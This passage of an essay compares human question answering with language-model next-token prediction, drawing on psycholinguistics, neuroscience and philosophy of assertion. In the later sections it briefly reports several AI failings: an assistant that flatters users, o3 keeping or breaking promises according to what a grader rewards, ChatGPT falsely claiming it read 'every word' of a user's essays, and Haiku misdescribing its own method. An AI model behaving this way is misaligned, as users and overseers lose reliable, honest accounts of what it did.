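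ChatGPT's result in Chinese is far below the human one, but a program that learned by predicting tokens can evidently learn to use phrases. If Zou and colleagues are right, people and models are two kinds of predictor that differ in how much of the earlier text they use at a phrase boundary.

### How well can people guess the next word?

People can also try a language model's training task. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people read passages from web pages and guess each next token before seeing it. The participants got 29% of their 18,530 guesses right. GPT-3 got 56% right on the same text, and a model with about one-thousandth as many parameters beat every participant. Practice didn't help much. Seven people who made more than 500 guesses, which took roughly five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

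Tokens are an unnatural unit for people, and the gap was considerably smaller when the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words. Readers' eye movements also suggest that words matter more than tokens. *Cognitive Processes of Probabilistic Prediction in Reading* found that the surprisal of a whole word matched these movements better than the surprisal of its first token alone. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) also points out that models may do better partly because they store more general knowledge than any person does.

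A model does more than name the most likely token, so Shlegeris and colleagues also tried to estimate the probabilities people would give. Nobody can list 50,000 probabilities, but people can say how much more likely one token is than another. If you divide every token's probability by the correct token's and add up the results, the correct token's probability is 1 divided by that total. In the invented Moon example, the total for "Neil" is about 1.61, so its probability is 1 divided by 1.61, or about 0.62. The researchers estimated this total from a small sample of comparisons made by 54 people.

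People did worse than small versions of GPT-2 on this test too. This result is less reliable than the first because some players found the scoring confusing, and players could choose from only 11 levels of confidence. They may have done worse more because people are bad at stating probabilities than because they have poor expectations about the next word.

Goldstein and colleagues asked 50 people to guess all 5,113 words of a podcast, and the average person was right 28% of the time. But the paper's figures imply that the group's most common guess for each word was right about 37% of the time, compared with about 36% for GPT-2. So one person's guess, like a single reply from a model, may be closer to a sample from their expectations than a report of the most likely word.

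Psychologists have long used such guesses, which they call cloze responses, to measure how predictable a word is. Yet a model's probabilities are better than people's guesses at predicting how much effort a word takes to read. In *Clozing the Gap*, Nair and Oh (2026) found evidence that this is because cloze tests give only coarse estimates, don't distinguish well between words with similar meanings, and are inaccurate for rare words. With 50 people, for example, the smallest probability above zero that a test can record is 0.02. If a word's true probability is 0.001, there is a 95% chance that nobody will guess it, in which case the test will record its probability as zero.

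People's guesses are also biased. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) cites earlier work showing that people guess common words, and words related to the preceding ones, more often than the statistics of text justify. So asking people what comes next may be a poor way to find out what they expect while reading, much as asking a model which word is likely can give a different result from measuring its probabilities.

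Shlegeris and colleagues explain why people write better than GPT-2 but predict text worse. A writer needs only one sensible continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones, including differences in wording that no reader would care about. For example, someone who knows that Armstrong was first can answer the Moon question without knowing how many writers would have begun with "an American astronaut". People's weakness at predicting text is some evidence against a simple version of the claim that they answer by predicting. They might still produce their replies by predicting their own next words, but they can't be relying on a model of public text as accurate as GPT-3's.

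## How do people produce an answer to a question?

When Alice asks Bob which country is south of Rwanda, he has to work out what she wants to know, find the fact in his memory and judge whether he can trust it. Then he has to decide what to tell her and put it into words. Some of these steps look much more like next-word prediction than others.

### From the question to the message

To understand a question, a listener has to recognise both its subject and what the speaker is trying to do by asking it. *Timing in Conversation* (Meyer, 2023) gives the example of a tourist who asks whether you know how to get to the train station and won't be satisfied with "Yes, I do." People can often tell what a speaker wants very early, as when a customer in a café hardly needs to hear more than "What can" before ordering.

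The listener then searches memory, and often senses whether they know the answer before finding it. In 1992, the psychologists Lynne Reder and Frank Ritter had people practise unfamiliar arithmetic problems until they remembered some of the answers. They then gave people less than a second to say whether they could remember a problem's answer or would have to calculate it. When a problem combined familiar numbers with a different operation, people tended to say they remembered the answer, though they had never worked it out.

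A person's first sense of knowing an answer can depend on how familiar the question looks. Similarly, Andrej Karpathy's familiar name led Claude 3.5 Haiku to credit him with a paper he didn't write. But a person who can't remember an answer can still calculate it or admit that they don't know. An assistant that reasons before it answers may be able to do the same.

The standard account of what happens next comes from *Speaking*, a 1989 book by the psycholinguist Willem Levelt. The speaker forms a message, a thought that isn't yet in words, then chooses words for it, arranges them grammatically, retrieves their sounds and plans the movements of the mouth. Having a name on the tip of your tongue is evidence for this account. You may know exactly which astronaut you mean, and perhaps his first initial, but be unable to produce his name. That is hard to explain unless knowing whom you mean is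 separate from retrieving the name.

People with damage to Wernicke's area, a region towards the back of the brain's left side, may speak at a normal pace but use words that don't match what they mean. UA.News' *Neurons active before words are spoken discovered in Wernicke's area* reports that researchers caused similar errors by stimulating this region in 13 people just before they spoke.

If people settle on a message before choosing their words, they avoid one problem that a base model has. In the example of the most populous nation in North America, "Mexico" was the most likely single reply because the probability of the correct answer was split among "United States", "USA" and other wordings. Someone who has already decided to name the United States may hesitate between "USA" and "United States", but won't say "Mexico" as a result.

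In a rival account, the psychologist Gary Dell proposed that information also flows backwards, from sounds to words. This would explain why people who mean "cat" say "rat" more often than we would expect if errors of meaning and errors of sound were independent. But like Levelt's theory, Dell's starts with something the speaker wants to say.

### Speaking and predicting as one system

Some theories connect speaking with prediction much more closely. In 2006, Franklin Chang, Dell and Kathryn Bock described a small neural network that learned grammar by predicting the next word of the sentences it received. The same network could then produce sentences, one word at a time. When it did so, its input included a representation of the message as well as the words so far. In effect it estimated

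p(next word | words so far, message)

This is probably the best version of the claim that people answer by predicting words, and it depends on the message. Without the message, such a network might still produce a grammatical sentence about an astronaut, but nothing in its input would favour the astronaut the speaker had in mind.

Other theories use speaking to explain how people predict what they hear. *Predictive language processing* (Gastaldon, Bonfiglio and colleagues, 2024) compares three of them. In one, from the psychologists Martin Pickering and Simon Garrod, speakers make a rough forecast of what they are about to say and can catch errors by comparing it with what they actually say. Listeners silently imitate the other person, infer what they mean, and use that meaning to forecast their words in the same way. In the other two theories, listeners use the full process of producing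 speech instead of a rough forecast. All three theories also allow listeners to predict without using speech production, through simple associations between words.

Some evidence supports the connection. Gastaldon and colleagues cite a study in which adults who were faster at naming members of a category were more likely to show brain activity associated with prediction. Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2026) scanned the brains of pairs of people while they talked to each other, and found that speaking and listening relied on very similar representations of language. Yamashita, Kubo and Nishimoto (2025), in *Conversational content is organized across multiple timescales in the brain*, found both shared and distinct representations.

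None of this implies that Bob finds his answer by predicting it. In Pickering and Garrod's theory, speakers decide to say something and then predict the result, so the prediction can't have produced the decision. Shared representations don't show that Bob predicts his answer either, because someone needs to know what "Burundi" means and how it sounds whether they are predicting, hearing or choosing the word.

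### A fifth of a second

In conversation, the gap between one person's turn and the next is typically about 200 milliseconds. But in laboratory experiments, people take 600 to 800 milliseconds to name a drawing of a common object, and often a second or more to prepare a simple sentence. So people in conversation must usually start preparing a reply while the other person is still talking.

In *Neural signatures of response planning occur midway through an incoming question*, Bögels, Magyari and Levinson looked for when this preparation starts. They asked people quiz questions in Dutch while recording electrical activity from the scalp. Each question had two versions. In a question about James Bond, for example, the clue "007" came either in the middle or as the last word.

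People answered 640 milliseconds after the question ended when the clue came early, and 950 milliseconds after when it came last. In both versions, the recordings began to change about half a second after the clue. When the clue came early, this change began on average 2.4 seconds before the question ended.

Some of that activity may come from remembering James Bond rather than getting ready to say his name. To separate the two, the researchers had other people listen to the same questions and memorise them without answering. The change was smaller in this group, so part of the change in the first group probably reflects preparing to speak. But over 90% of the second group said they had automatically tried to find the answers.

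*A speech planning network for interactive language use* (Castellucci, Kovach and colleagues, 2022) reports more precise recordings, from electrodes inside the skulls of eight neurosurgical patients. The patients answered questions of the same kind, such as how many eyebrows a healthy person has. Activity in a network towards the front of the brain rose just after the key word and usually fell before the patient spoke. Of 124 recording sites that had shown this pattern in six of the patients, 81% were also active when the patients prepared to turn a noun into its plural, 60% when they prepared to repeat a word, and 19% when they prepared to press a button. The activity is therefore less likely to have been only a sign of understanding the question or paying attention.

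The same network was most active before the patients' turns in free conversation. When researchers disrupted these regions with electrical stimulation, patients gave wrong answers and replied more slowly, according to *A frontal cortical network is critical for language planning during spoken interaction*. Stimulating areas that control the mouth caused pronunciation problems instead. The planning network therefore seems to contribute to the answer itself.

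It is less clear how much of a reply people prepare early. *The role of answer content and length when preparing answers to questions* discusses the possibility that they prepare the content early and the wording late. In one experiment it describes, people memorised a sentence and said it half a second to a second later. They started sooner when the sentence was short, which suggests that they still had some of the wording to prepare. *Ultrasound measurements of interactive turn-taking in question-answer sequences* found that people delay preparing their tongues to speak even when they can start planning early.

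People also don't always start planning as soon as they can. Meyer describes an experiment in which people took turns describing sets of four pictures. They could see their own pictures from the start, but usually didn't look at them until their partner was about to name the last object. People also often begin speaking with only a word or two ready. Someone may say "Well..." to take their turn, and then hesitate or correct themselves. In this respect people resemble a model that writes from left to right, since both can begin a sentence before the rest of it is settled.

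The quiz results show that a person can have the content of an answer well before it is time to say it. They do not show that people differ from models in planning ahead, because Haiku also chose the rhyme "rabbit" before it wrote the line.

### Saying what a model wouldn't expect

The most direct comparison between speakers and next-word prediction comes from *Information-making processes in the speaker's brain drive human conversations*, a study led by the neuroscientist Ariel Goldstein, who also led the podcast study of listeners. Goldstein, Wang and colleagues recorded brain activity from electrodes in four epilepsy patients as the patients talked with family, friends and hospital staff. They collected about 100 hours of conversation during the patients' hospital stays, split evenly between speaking and listening. The patients said about 230,000 words and heard about 290,000.

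The researchers used two language models, Llama-2 and GPT-2, to estimate the probability of each word from the words before it. Llama-2's top prediction was correct for about 25% of the words. Its top 22 predictions included the correct word about 70% of the time, and its top 167 did so 90% of the time. The researchers called the most predictable 30% of words probable and the least predictable 30% improbable.

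All four patients and the people talking to them paused 100 to 150 milliseconds longer before improbable words than before probable ones. The difference remained when the researchers compared only words that were probable in one context and improbable in another, so the longer pauses weren't just due to rare words being harder to say.

For the brain recordings, they used the same kind of formula as in the podcast study, and compared how well it worked for the two groups of words:

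| | Which words did the formula fit better? | Where? |
|---|---|---|
| Listening, before the word | probable | mainly one region at the front of the brain |
| Listening, after the word | improbable | 52 of 119 electrodes (13 favoured probable words) |
| Speaking, before the word | improbable | 110 of 123 electrodes (4 favoured probable words) |

The result for brain activity before a heard word is in doubt, because a formula can appear to show prediction when neighbouring words are merely related. Azizpour, Westner and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing prediction in the brain*, also reanalysed earlier recordings and concluded that this activity doesn't show prediction, although the journal eLife assessed their evidence as incomplete. This problem is less likely to explain the speaking result. Earlier words reveal more about a probable word than about an improbable one, so the error should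 have favoured probable words.

The longer pauses could still have contributed. If a speaker pauses longer before an improbable word, the half-second before that word contains less activity from saying the previous one, which may make the signal for the coming word easier to detect. Comparing the same words in different contexts doesn't rule this out, because the pauses differed there too.

Goldstein's team thinks that speakers have an extra process for producing informative words. In the first version of their paper, *Information-making processes in the speaker's brain drive human conversations forward* (2024), they concluded that language models lack such a process. In a 2025 revision, they argued more cautiously that choosing words by probability does not easily capture the communicative intent that guides a speaker.

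### Improbable to whom?

Llama-2 and GPT-2 estimated each word's probability from a transcript. The speaker also knew what they wanted to say. A word can be very unlikely given the transcript and very likely given the message, as this sum makes clear:

p(word | context) = Σ p(message | context) × p(word | context, message)

The sum runs over every message that the speaker might have had in mind. Goldstein and colleagues mention a patient whose family knows that the patient loves frozen bananas. Suppose that, to an outsider, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that this patient will ask for frozen bananas after the words "I'd like some", and that if the patient does want them, the next word is "frozen" with probability 0.8. If no other wish would lead to "frozen", the outsider should give the word a probability of 0.0008, which is a surprisal of 7.13. For the patient, who knows the message, the surprisal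 is only 0.22, so nearly all of the outsider's surprisal comes from not knowing what the patient wants.

So a speaker who always chose the most probable word for their message would still produce many words to which GPT-2 assigned a low probability. Researchers can't use the recordings to distinguish such a speaker from one with a special process for surprising words. The pauses might be time spent deciding on a message, or retrieving a word that the conversation hasn't already brought to mind.

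Speech errors provide some evidence that both the message and the preceding words influence what people say. Upadhye and Futrell, in *Examining Future Context Predictability Effects in Word-form Variation and Word Choice*, studied slips that people had corrected in recorded telephone conversations, such as "And I wasn't, I didn't mean that". Both "wasn't" and "didn't" are natural after "And I", but only "didn't" fits "mean that". They measured how well each word fitted what came later by

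log p(word | earlier words, later words) − log p(word | earlier words)

If "didn't" has a probability of 0.02 after "And I", and 0.5 once we also know that "mean that" comes next, its score is log 25, or about 3.2. The score for "wasn't" would be negative.

The researchers then tried to predict which word in the whole vocabulary a speaker had said by mistake. Words were more likely to be slips if they were common or likely to follow the preceding words, and less likely if they fitted the rest of the sentence. A slip like "wasn't" may therefore occur when something close to next-word prediction briefly overrides what the speaker means. But Upadhye and Futrell studied only slips that the speakers had corrected, and people are more likely to correct a word that doesn't fit what they are about to say.

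Goldstein's team used the two models to measure how predictable people's words were. They never recorded the models' internal activity while the models generated text, so they also didn't look for an extra process inside a language model. To compare people and models directly, researchers could have a model hold conversations, sort its words in the same way, and test whether its internal activity contains more information about the coming word before improbable words than before probable ones.

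People can take longer over a difficult question, but GPT-2 and Llama-2 do the same amount of computation for every token, given a context of the same length. Newer models can write pages of reasoning before they reply, as Goldstein and colleagues acknowledge in their revised version. That reasoning affects the probability of the answer in the same way as the message in the sum above, and it can make a word likely that would have been very unlikely after the question alone. However, the patient's message came from a liking for bananas, whereas the model samples its reasoning from its own probabilities.

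### Replies that fit without answering

People sometimes do little more than continue a familiar text. If you say "Twinkle twinkle" to an English-speaking adult, they can add "little star" without thinking about stars. A waiter says "Enjoy your meal" and the customer says "You too." Neurologists have known since the nineteenth century that some people who lose most of their speech after a stroke can still count, swear or recite a prayer. They can do this when they can't put a simple request into words, so reciting familiar words and composing new sentences must be at least partly separate abilities.

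People can answer a factual question without noticing that it contains a mistake. In 1981, the psychologists Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. About 80% said "two", although they knew that Noah had the ark. People did notice the mistake when the question named Nixon instead. Moses and Noah are both Old Testament figures with a famous story about water, and listeners seem to accept a name that roughly fits.

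In later experiments, people missed many of the wrong names even after a warning to look for them, so those who answer "two" don't seem to be just helpfully assuming that the asker meant Noah. Planning an answer early may also contribute to the mistake, since "how many animals of each kind" already suggests both the story and the answer. *Planning versus comprehension in turn-taking* (Bögels, Casillas and Levinson, 2017), a follow-up to the quiz study, found that people who replied quickly showed weaker signs of anticipating the rest of the question.

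"Two" is a likely word after the question about Moses, and it is also what these people remember about Noah. Whichever led them to say it, we call the answer a mistake because Erickson and Mattson asked about Moses, not about Noah or which word tends to follow "ark".

People's replies to a survey can depend on who is asking. In 1968, Howard Schuman and Jean Converse had Black residents of Detroit interviewed by either a Black or a white interviewer. When asked whether they could trust most white people, some or none, 35% of those with a white interviewer said most, compared with 7% of those with a Black interviewer. Some of them were evidently adjusting their replies to the interviewer, though the percentages don't show whether they were being polite to white interviewers, trying to seem loyal to Black ones, or both.

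People will even give opinions about things that don't exist. Around 1980, George Bishop and colleagues asked residents of the Cincinnati area about a fictitious "Public Affairs Act of 1975", and about a third gave an opinion on whether to repeal it. Far fewer did so when the interviewer first offered them the option of saying they had no opinion. Some may have guessed from the name what the Act was about and answered accordingly. Others may have given an opinion because they were asked for one, much as a base model gives a date when the next part of a sentence should be a birthday.

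People come closest to producing likely text when they explain their own reasons. In a study Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40% chose the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. When asked why, they cited things like the quality of the knit. Nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson thought people answer such questions by drawing on common ideas about what makes someone choose a product. Haiku did much the same when it described the school method of addition instead of the one it had used.

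In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. In some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed no more than about a quarter of the switches. In the other cases they usually gave reasons, and some mentioned details, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had. The researchers found few differences in detail, emotion or certainty between these explanations and the ones people gave for their real choices, so people may also make up some of their reasons for real choices. There is usually nothing else to check an explanation of a preference between two faces against, whereas if Bob invents a reason for believing that Burundi is south of Rwanda, Alice can still check the belief on a map.

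## Can a text predictor answer a question, or only produce text that serves as an answer?

Suppose a sound engineer tests a microphone by saying, "The first person to walk on the Moon was Neil Armstrong." Someone in the next room who had been wondering who it was can find out from the loudspeaker. But the engineer hasn't answered their question, or even claimed anything about the Moon. *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) uses a similar case to distinguish saying a sentence from asserting it, which means putting it forward as true.

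Philosophers have written more about whether machines can assert things than about whether they can answer questions. People normally answer a factual question by asserting something, so the conditions for assertion are a good guide to the conditions for answering. Williams and Bayne review accounts on which a speaker must understand the words, be able to have beliefs and intentions, have some grasp of what the hearer thinks, and be subject to the norms of assertion, such as not stating what you have no reason to believe. Bob meets all of these conditions when he tells Alice that he thinks it's Burundi.

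### Intending to tell somebody something

According to an influential account by the philosopher Paul Grice, Bob intends Alice to believe that Burundi is south of Rwanda, to recognise that he intends her to believe it, and to believe it partly because she recognises this. If he had left an atlas open at the right page, she might have learned the same fact, but he wouldn't have told her.

A base model seems to fail this test, since nothing in "The first person to walk on the Moon was" shows that anybody wants to know. An assistant is a harder case, because its conversation format marks the user's words as coming from someone, and raters have rewarded replies they found useful.

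In 2020, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that training on text alone can't produce communicative intent. They defined meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is what a speaker intends to communicate with it. Understanding an expression means recovering i from e, but text contains only the expressions.

Bender and Koller illustrated this with two people stranded on separate islands who message each other through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable and learns to predict one person's replies without knowing what any of the words refer to. It then cuts the cable and takes that person's place. It can keep up small talk, but Bender and Koller expect it to be no help when a bear attacks the other islander, who asks how to make a weapon out of sticks.

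That prediction has not held for language models, which can give sensible advice about bears. They are trained on far more text than two islanders could write, including many explanations of what people meant by what they said. But correct words alone don't show an intention to inform anyone. Even an octopus that gave good advice could send "Neil Armstrong" down the cable with no idea that a person was waiting for a reply.

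Tiehen (2026), in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, reaches a similar conclusion through an argument about causes:

1. Language models can't learn or understand causal relations.
2. Understanding other minds, which psychologists call having a theory of mind, requires a theory about causes, such as what leads people to believe things.
3. So language models have no theory of mind.
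4. Speech acts such as asserting require intentions like the ones Grice described, and those require a theory of mind.
5. So language models can't perform speech acts.

For the first step, Tiehen draws on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between observing that two things go together and knowing what would happen if you changed one of them. A falling barometer goes with a coming storm, but pushing the needle down won't make it rain. Tiehen accepts that models do fairly well on tests of theory of mind, but thinks they use a different mechanism from people. His evidence is that models don't show a kind of behaviour we should expect from a system with a theory of mind.

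The first step is more plausible for base models than for assistants, because base models learn only from existing text, though that text includes reports of experiments in which people pushed the needle. An assistant may also have practised changing a line of code, running it and checking whether it still failed, which counts as intervention even if the assistant draws the wrong lessons from it. The fourth step may also be too demanding. Williams and Bayne cite evidence that adults often get through a conversation with much cruder guesses about each other's thoughts than Grice's account requires.

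The way assistants are trained gives a different reason to doubt that they have Grice's intentions. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, point out that training on feedback rewards particular texts, and nothing guarantees that it will consistently favour texts that express a particular message. For example, a user might ask a flattering assistant whether P or Q is right and add, "I think it's P." The assistant starts its answer with "yes" only because raters like the word, so it says "Yes, it's P" when P is right and "Yes, it's Q" when Q is right.

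They add that an intention is usually a commitment, which rules out some later choices. Claude 3.5 Haiku did something like this when it settled on "rabbit" before writing the line that ended with it, but it was committed to a word, and Grice's account requires an aim about what a reader will believe. The experiments on graders come a little closer, since a late version of o3 kept or broke a promise depending on what it had learned that a grader rewarded. Adjusting to what somebody wants is part of informing them, though it is also part of flattering them.

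### Having something to lose

Butlin and Viebahn's (2025) account in *AI assertion* depends less on the speaker's thoughts. They argue that an asserter must produce output whose function is to describe things, and that those it deals with must be able to sanction it. Base models fail the first requirement because they can write something false while working properly. Developers tune some assistants to be correct, so the assistants' output may have a descriptive function, but Butlin and Viebahn think these assistants fail the second requirement.

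As Williams and Bayne explain Butlin and Viebahn's view, a speaker can be sanctioned only if people keep track of its credibility, it is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for it. People do keep track of which assistants are reliable, and training on human ratings might count as sensitivity. But losing its reputation doesn't seem to be bad for an assistant. Butlin and Viebahn suggest that it would probably have to be conscious, or care about something, to have interests that could be harmed.

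They defend the last part with an imaginary thermometer that has a button people press when a reading is wrong. After enough presses, it cleans and recalibrates itself. The thermometer is sensitive to complaints, but it would be odd to say that it asserts anything or that pressing the button punishes it.

The example is persuasive about thermometers, but our reluctance to say that a thermometer asserts things may have little to do with its lack of interests. A thermometer also can't explain a reading, defend it or take it back, and an assistant can do all three. A stranger who gives a tourist directions may also lose nothing by being wrong, since they will never meet again. Butlin and Viebahn can reply that the stranger is at least the kind of being who can be sanctioned. That reply preserves their condition, but it doesn't explain why it should matter that the stranger can be sanctioned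 when nobody is going to do it.

Leighton (2025), in *Do LLMs Speak?*, similarly distinguishes tracking the norms of language from being responsible under them, and holds that models do only the first. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues that language models can't be cooperative partners in conversation, because such partners respect each other, we owe respect to those who respect us, and we owe models no such respect. This argument will persuade only readers who are already sure that we don't owe models respect.

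Perhaps someone else is responsible for the model's output. The philosopher Philip Nickel compares machine speech to that of an eight-year-old whose father sends her to the shop for flour. The father is making the request, even though she says the words. The comparison fits an airline that uses a chatbot to tell passengers its refund policy, because the airline has decided to stand behind the chatbot's answers. It fits the Moon question less well, because no employee of OpenAI or Anthropic chose the words "Neil Armstrong", and a company can offer a general assistant without endorsing everything it writes.

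### Toddlers and games of make-believe

Williams and Bayne think both sides are partly right. When a toddler is asked what they did today and replies "zoo!", it isn't clear that they have asserted anything, because they may have only a vague idea of what the word means and of what their parent already knows, and nobody holds them fully responsible for getting it right. But the toddler is doing more than making a noise. Williams and Bayne call this proto-assertion, which has some of the features of assertion, or has them only partially. They think chatbots make proto-assertions too.

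Williams and Bayne compare chatbots to toddlers only in a limited way. An assistant can explain its claims, withdraw a mistake and write a false sentence in a story without presenting it as fact, all of which most toddlers do badly. Its understanding may be partial, like a blind person's understanding of "red", which comes from how the word relates to other words. Williams and Bayne also cite work on truth directions, and on internal patterns that switch a model to a task such as naming capitals, as signs that models have states a little like beliefs and intentions. A base model may have some of these states too, but it doesn't have the job of informing anyone, so it is further from making assertions.

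Mitchell Green and Jan Michel object that it isn't clear what it would mean to promise or assert something to some degree. This is convincing for bets, since people have to know whether anyone owes money. But an ability can develop gradually even if each use of it either counts or doesn't, and nobody needs a sharp boundary for most factual questions.

In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) offers a different compromise, arguing that a chatbot's output literally means nothing but that users play a game of make-believe in which it does. When a child pretends the carpet is lava, the carpet is a prop that determines what to imagine. The text on the screen is a prop in the same sense, and users imagine that a speaker produced it.

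A game of make-believe can teach people facts. If someone tells you that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot, you imagine a boot and learn where a real town is. Likewise, when Siri gives "Ouagadougou" as the capital of Burkina Faso, you can pretend that Siri told you this and learn the capital.

Mallory developed the view partly to defend users against the charge that they are deluded. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. His secretary had watched him work on it for months, but after a few exchanges with the program she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum took such reactions as evidence of delusion. Mallory thinks the secretary was imagining a listener, just as people can cry at a film without believing that anyone has died.

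Most people who ask a chatbot about the Moon don't feel that they are playing a game. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) replies that when a friend tells you to look at Orion's belt, you look at the stars without thinking about the hunter. A more serious objection, from Williams and Bayne, is that a chatbot really is closer than a calculator to being a speaker. Mallory sees no deep difference between the two, except that the chatbot is a better prop. Pretence also can't be what makes the reply reliable, because a child who sincerely believes that Siri is a person learns the capital of Burkina Faso just as well.

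### Do the words mean anything?

Mallory accepts that the output is literally meaningless. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) defend this view at length in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that what words mean on a particular occasion depends partly on the speaker's intentions, and that models lack the right intentions.

In an example from Hattiangadi and Schoubye, Sita mistakes an object in a window for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that Sita said something false, even though her listeners could have interpreted her sentence as a true one about the baseball bat. If so, her intention determined which kind of bat she was talking about. They argue that when a model writes "bat", nothing determines which kind the word refers to.

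They support the second premise by noting that a model starts with the same list of numbers for "bat" whichever kind of bat the text is about, but this is true only of the first step. Stone and Stojnić explain that later layers represent a word such as "racket" differently depending on whether the surrounding text is about tennis or noise. This difference could determine which word the model is using, and researchers could test it by swapping one representation for the other, as they did with Texas and California.

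Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, argues that the output can have meaning without any of Grice's intentions. He relies on a distinction from the philosopher J. L. Austin:

- In a phatic act, someone utters words as words of a language, with its grammar.
- In a locutionary act, they do so knowing what the words mean.
- In an illocutionary act, they also commit themselves in some way, for example by claiming or promising something.

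Green can say "Mbwa anabweka" knowing only that it is Swahili and that the noun comes first. He performs a phatic act, and his words still mean that the dog barks, so they can be true. Dust that happened to settle in the shape of those letters wouldn't form words, because grammar had no influence on where it fell. Grammar does influence what a language model writes, so Green concludes that models perform at least phatic acts and that their words keep their usual meaning. He leaves open whether models perform illocutionary acts.

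Hattiangadi and Schoubye compare a model's output to a trail in the sand that an ant has accidentally made in the shape of a sentence. That comparison understates how much the output depends on what people have written, but they have a better argument. If English words had meant completely different things while the patterns in the text stayed the same, a model would have learned the same parameters and written the same replies, so it responds to patterns and not to meanings. Green could accept this, because on his view the language community gives the model's words their meaning. If English speakers had used "Neil Armstrong" as the name of a river, the name would have referred to the river in the model's output too.

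Slips of the tongue support Green. Stone and Stojnić imagine a speaker who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but says "rats" instead. The speaker has said something false about rats, and would be marked wrong in a quiz, despite not intending to mention rats. This is compatible with Sita's case, because a speaker's intention may help determine which of two words with the same spelling is being used, while the community determines what each word means.

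Stone and Stojnić also think that criticism of chatbots depends on the chatbots' words having meaning. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help choose essays to send to a literary agent. It told her that it was reading "every word" and praised lines she hadn't written. We can call those claims false only if we take the sentences to mean what they normally mean.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say that we supply the meaning. They call it ersatz meaning and agree that people can gain knowledge from it. If someone asks whether any mammals can fly and a chatbot mentions bats, the user naturally interprets the reply in the way that makes it relevant and useful. On their view, the reply "Buzz Aldrin" would be false under the interpretation any user would give it, while on Green's view it would simply be false. A user would check the reply the same way in either case.

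Nor would a victory for Green show that models answer questions. The sound engineer's sentence about Armstrong has its ordinary meaning too.

### Who is being asked?

The bare model is probably not what answers a question. In 2023 Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds proposed treating an assistant's replies as role play, so that we can say what the character the model plays believes or wants without saying the same of the model.

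*Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023) compares a language model with a person playing twenty questions. The person thinks of an object, perhaps a kettle, and sticks to it. A model can give consistent "yes" or "no" replies without having chosen an object. When the guesser gives up, the model names an object that fits those replies. If the guesser has the model generate that last reply again, it may name a different object that also fits. In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), Shanahan describes the model as a simulator that keeps a set of possible characters "in superposition", and each reply narrows the set.

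A newer assistant could write "kettle" in its hidden reasoning before the game starts. If the software keeps that text for later turns, its replies will depend on it, much as a person's answers depend on the object they chose.

Role play also helps to classify errors. A model whose training text ended in 2021 might say that France are football's world champions, although Argentina won in 2022. The character is giving outdated information in good faith. Another character might say the same thing to deceive, and the user would need more than that sentence to tell the two cases apart.

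The philosopher David Chalmers goes further than this in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, where he describes what users talk to as a "quasi-agent" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes his definition, on which a system quasi-believes something if it is "behaviorally interpretable" as believing it. Some philosophers, known as interpretivists, think this is what belief itself is. Chalmers uses the new word so that he can describe chatbots without settling whether the interpretivists are right. He says that it takes little to have a quasi-belief. A robot vacuum cleaner with a map of a flat quasi-believes that the flat has a certain shape.

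Chalmers then attributes the quasi-beliefs to the thread, a series of processing steps in which each step receives the conversation so far from the one before. He rules out the model's parameters because they do nothing until a computer runs them. He rules out a particular computer because a company may send successive messages in one conversation to different machines. He also rules out a program running across several machines, because the company can switch models partway through without seeming to replace whoever the user was talking to.

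According to the forum post *Are LLMs Persisting Interlocutors*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch's *AI consciousness: A centrist manifesto* (2025) calls the lasting companion in a conversation with a chatbot an illusion. One message may go to a data centre in Vancouver and the next to one in Virginia, and Birch thinks the companion exists only as a fictional character, like Frodo. The post replies with Chalmers's argument that an online shopping basket also depends on many machines, but is a real virtual object that you can put things in. A chatbot, unlike Frodo, can also respond to what you write.

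That shows that something persists, but a shopping basket also persists, and it doesn't answer questions. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) goes further and argues that the characters have minds, which emerge as the user and the model each try to predict the other. It takes no position on whether the characters are conscious.

Congdon objects that a single instruction, such as telling a chatbot to play a villain, can reverse its quasi-beliefs. A user could likewise have an assistant play a character who thinks the Moon landings were faked. But people can play roles too, and if the assistant names Armstrong again as soon as the user ends the role-play, the best interpretation of its whole behaviour is that it quasi-believed throughout that he walked on the Moon. In twenty questions, by contrast, no single object explains all the replies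 that the software could have generated. If the assistant answers "Neil Armstrong" however often the user regenerates the reply, that is better evidence of a quasi-belief than giving the answer once.

### Relying on the reply

Suppose a user copies "Neil Armstrong" into their homework. The views imply different descriptions of what they relied on:

| View | What the reply is | What the user relies on |
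|---|---|---|
| Output has no meaning of its own | a string that the user interprets | the natural interpretation usually being true |
| Output has its usual meaning | a name, which perhaps nobody asserted | the words usually being true |
| Make-believe | an answer inside a game | the game being a good guide to facts, as a map is |
| Proto-assertion | something close to a claim | a partial speaker that can explain and correct itself |
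| Role play | a character's line | the character being well informed and honest |
| Quasi-belief | what the thread quasi-believes | its quasi-beliefs about such things being accurate |

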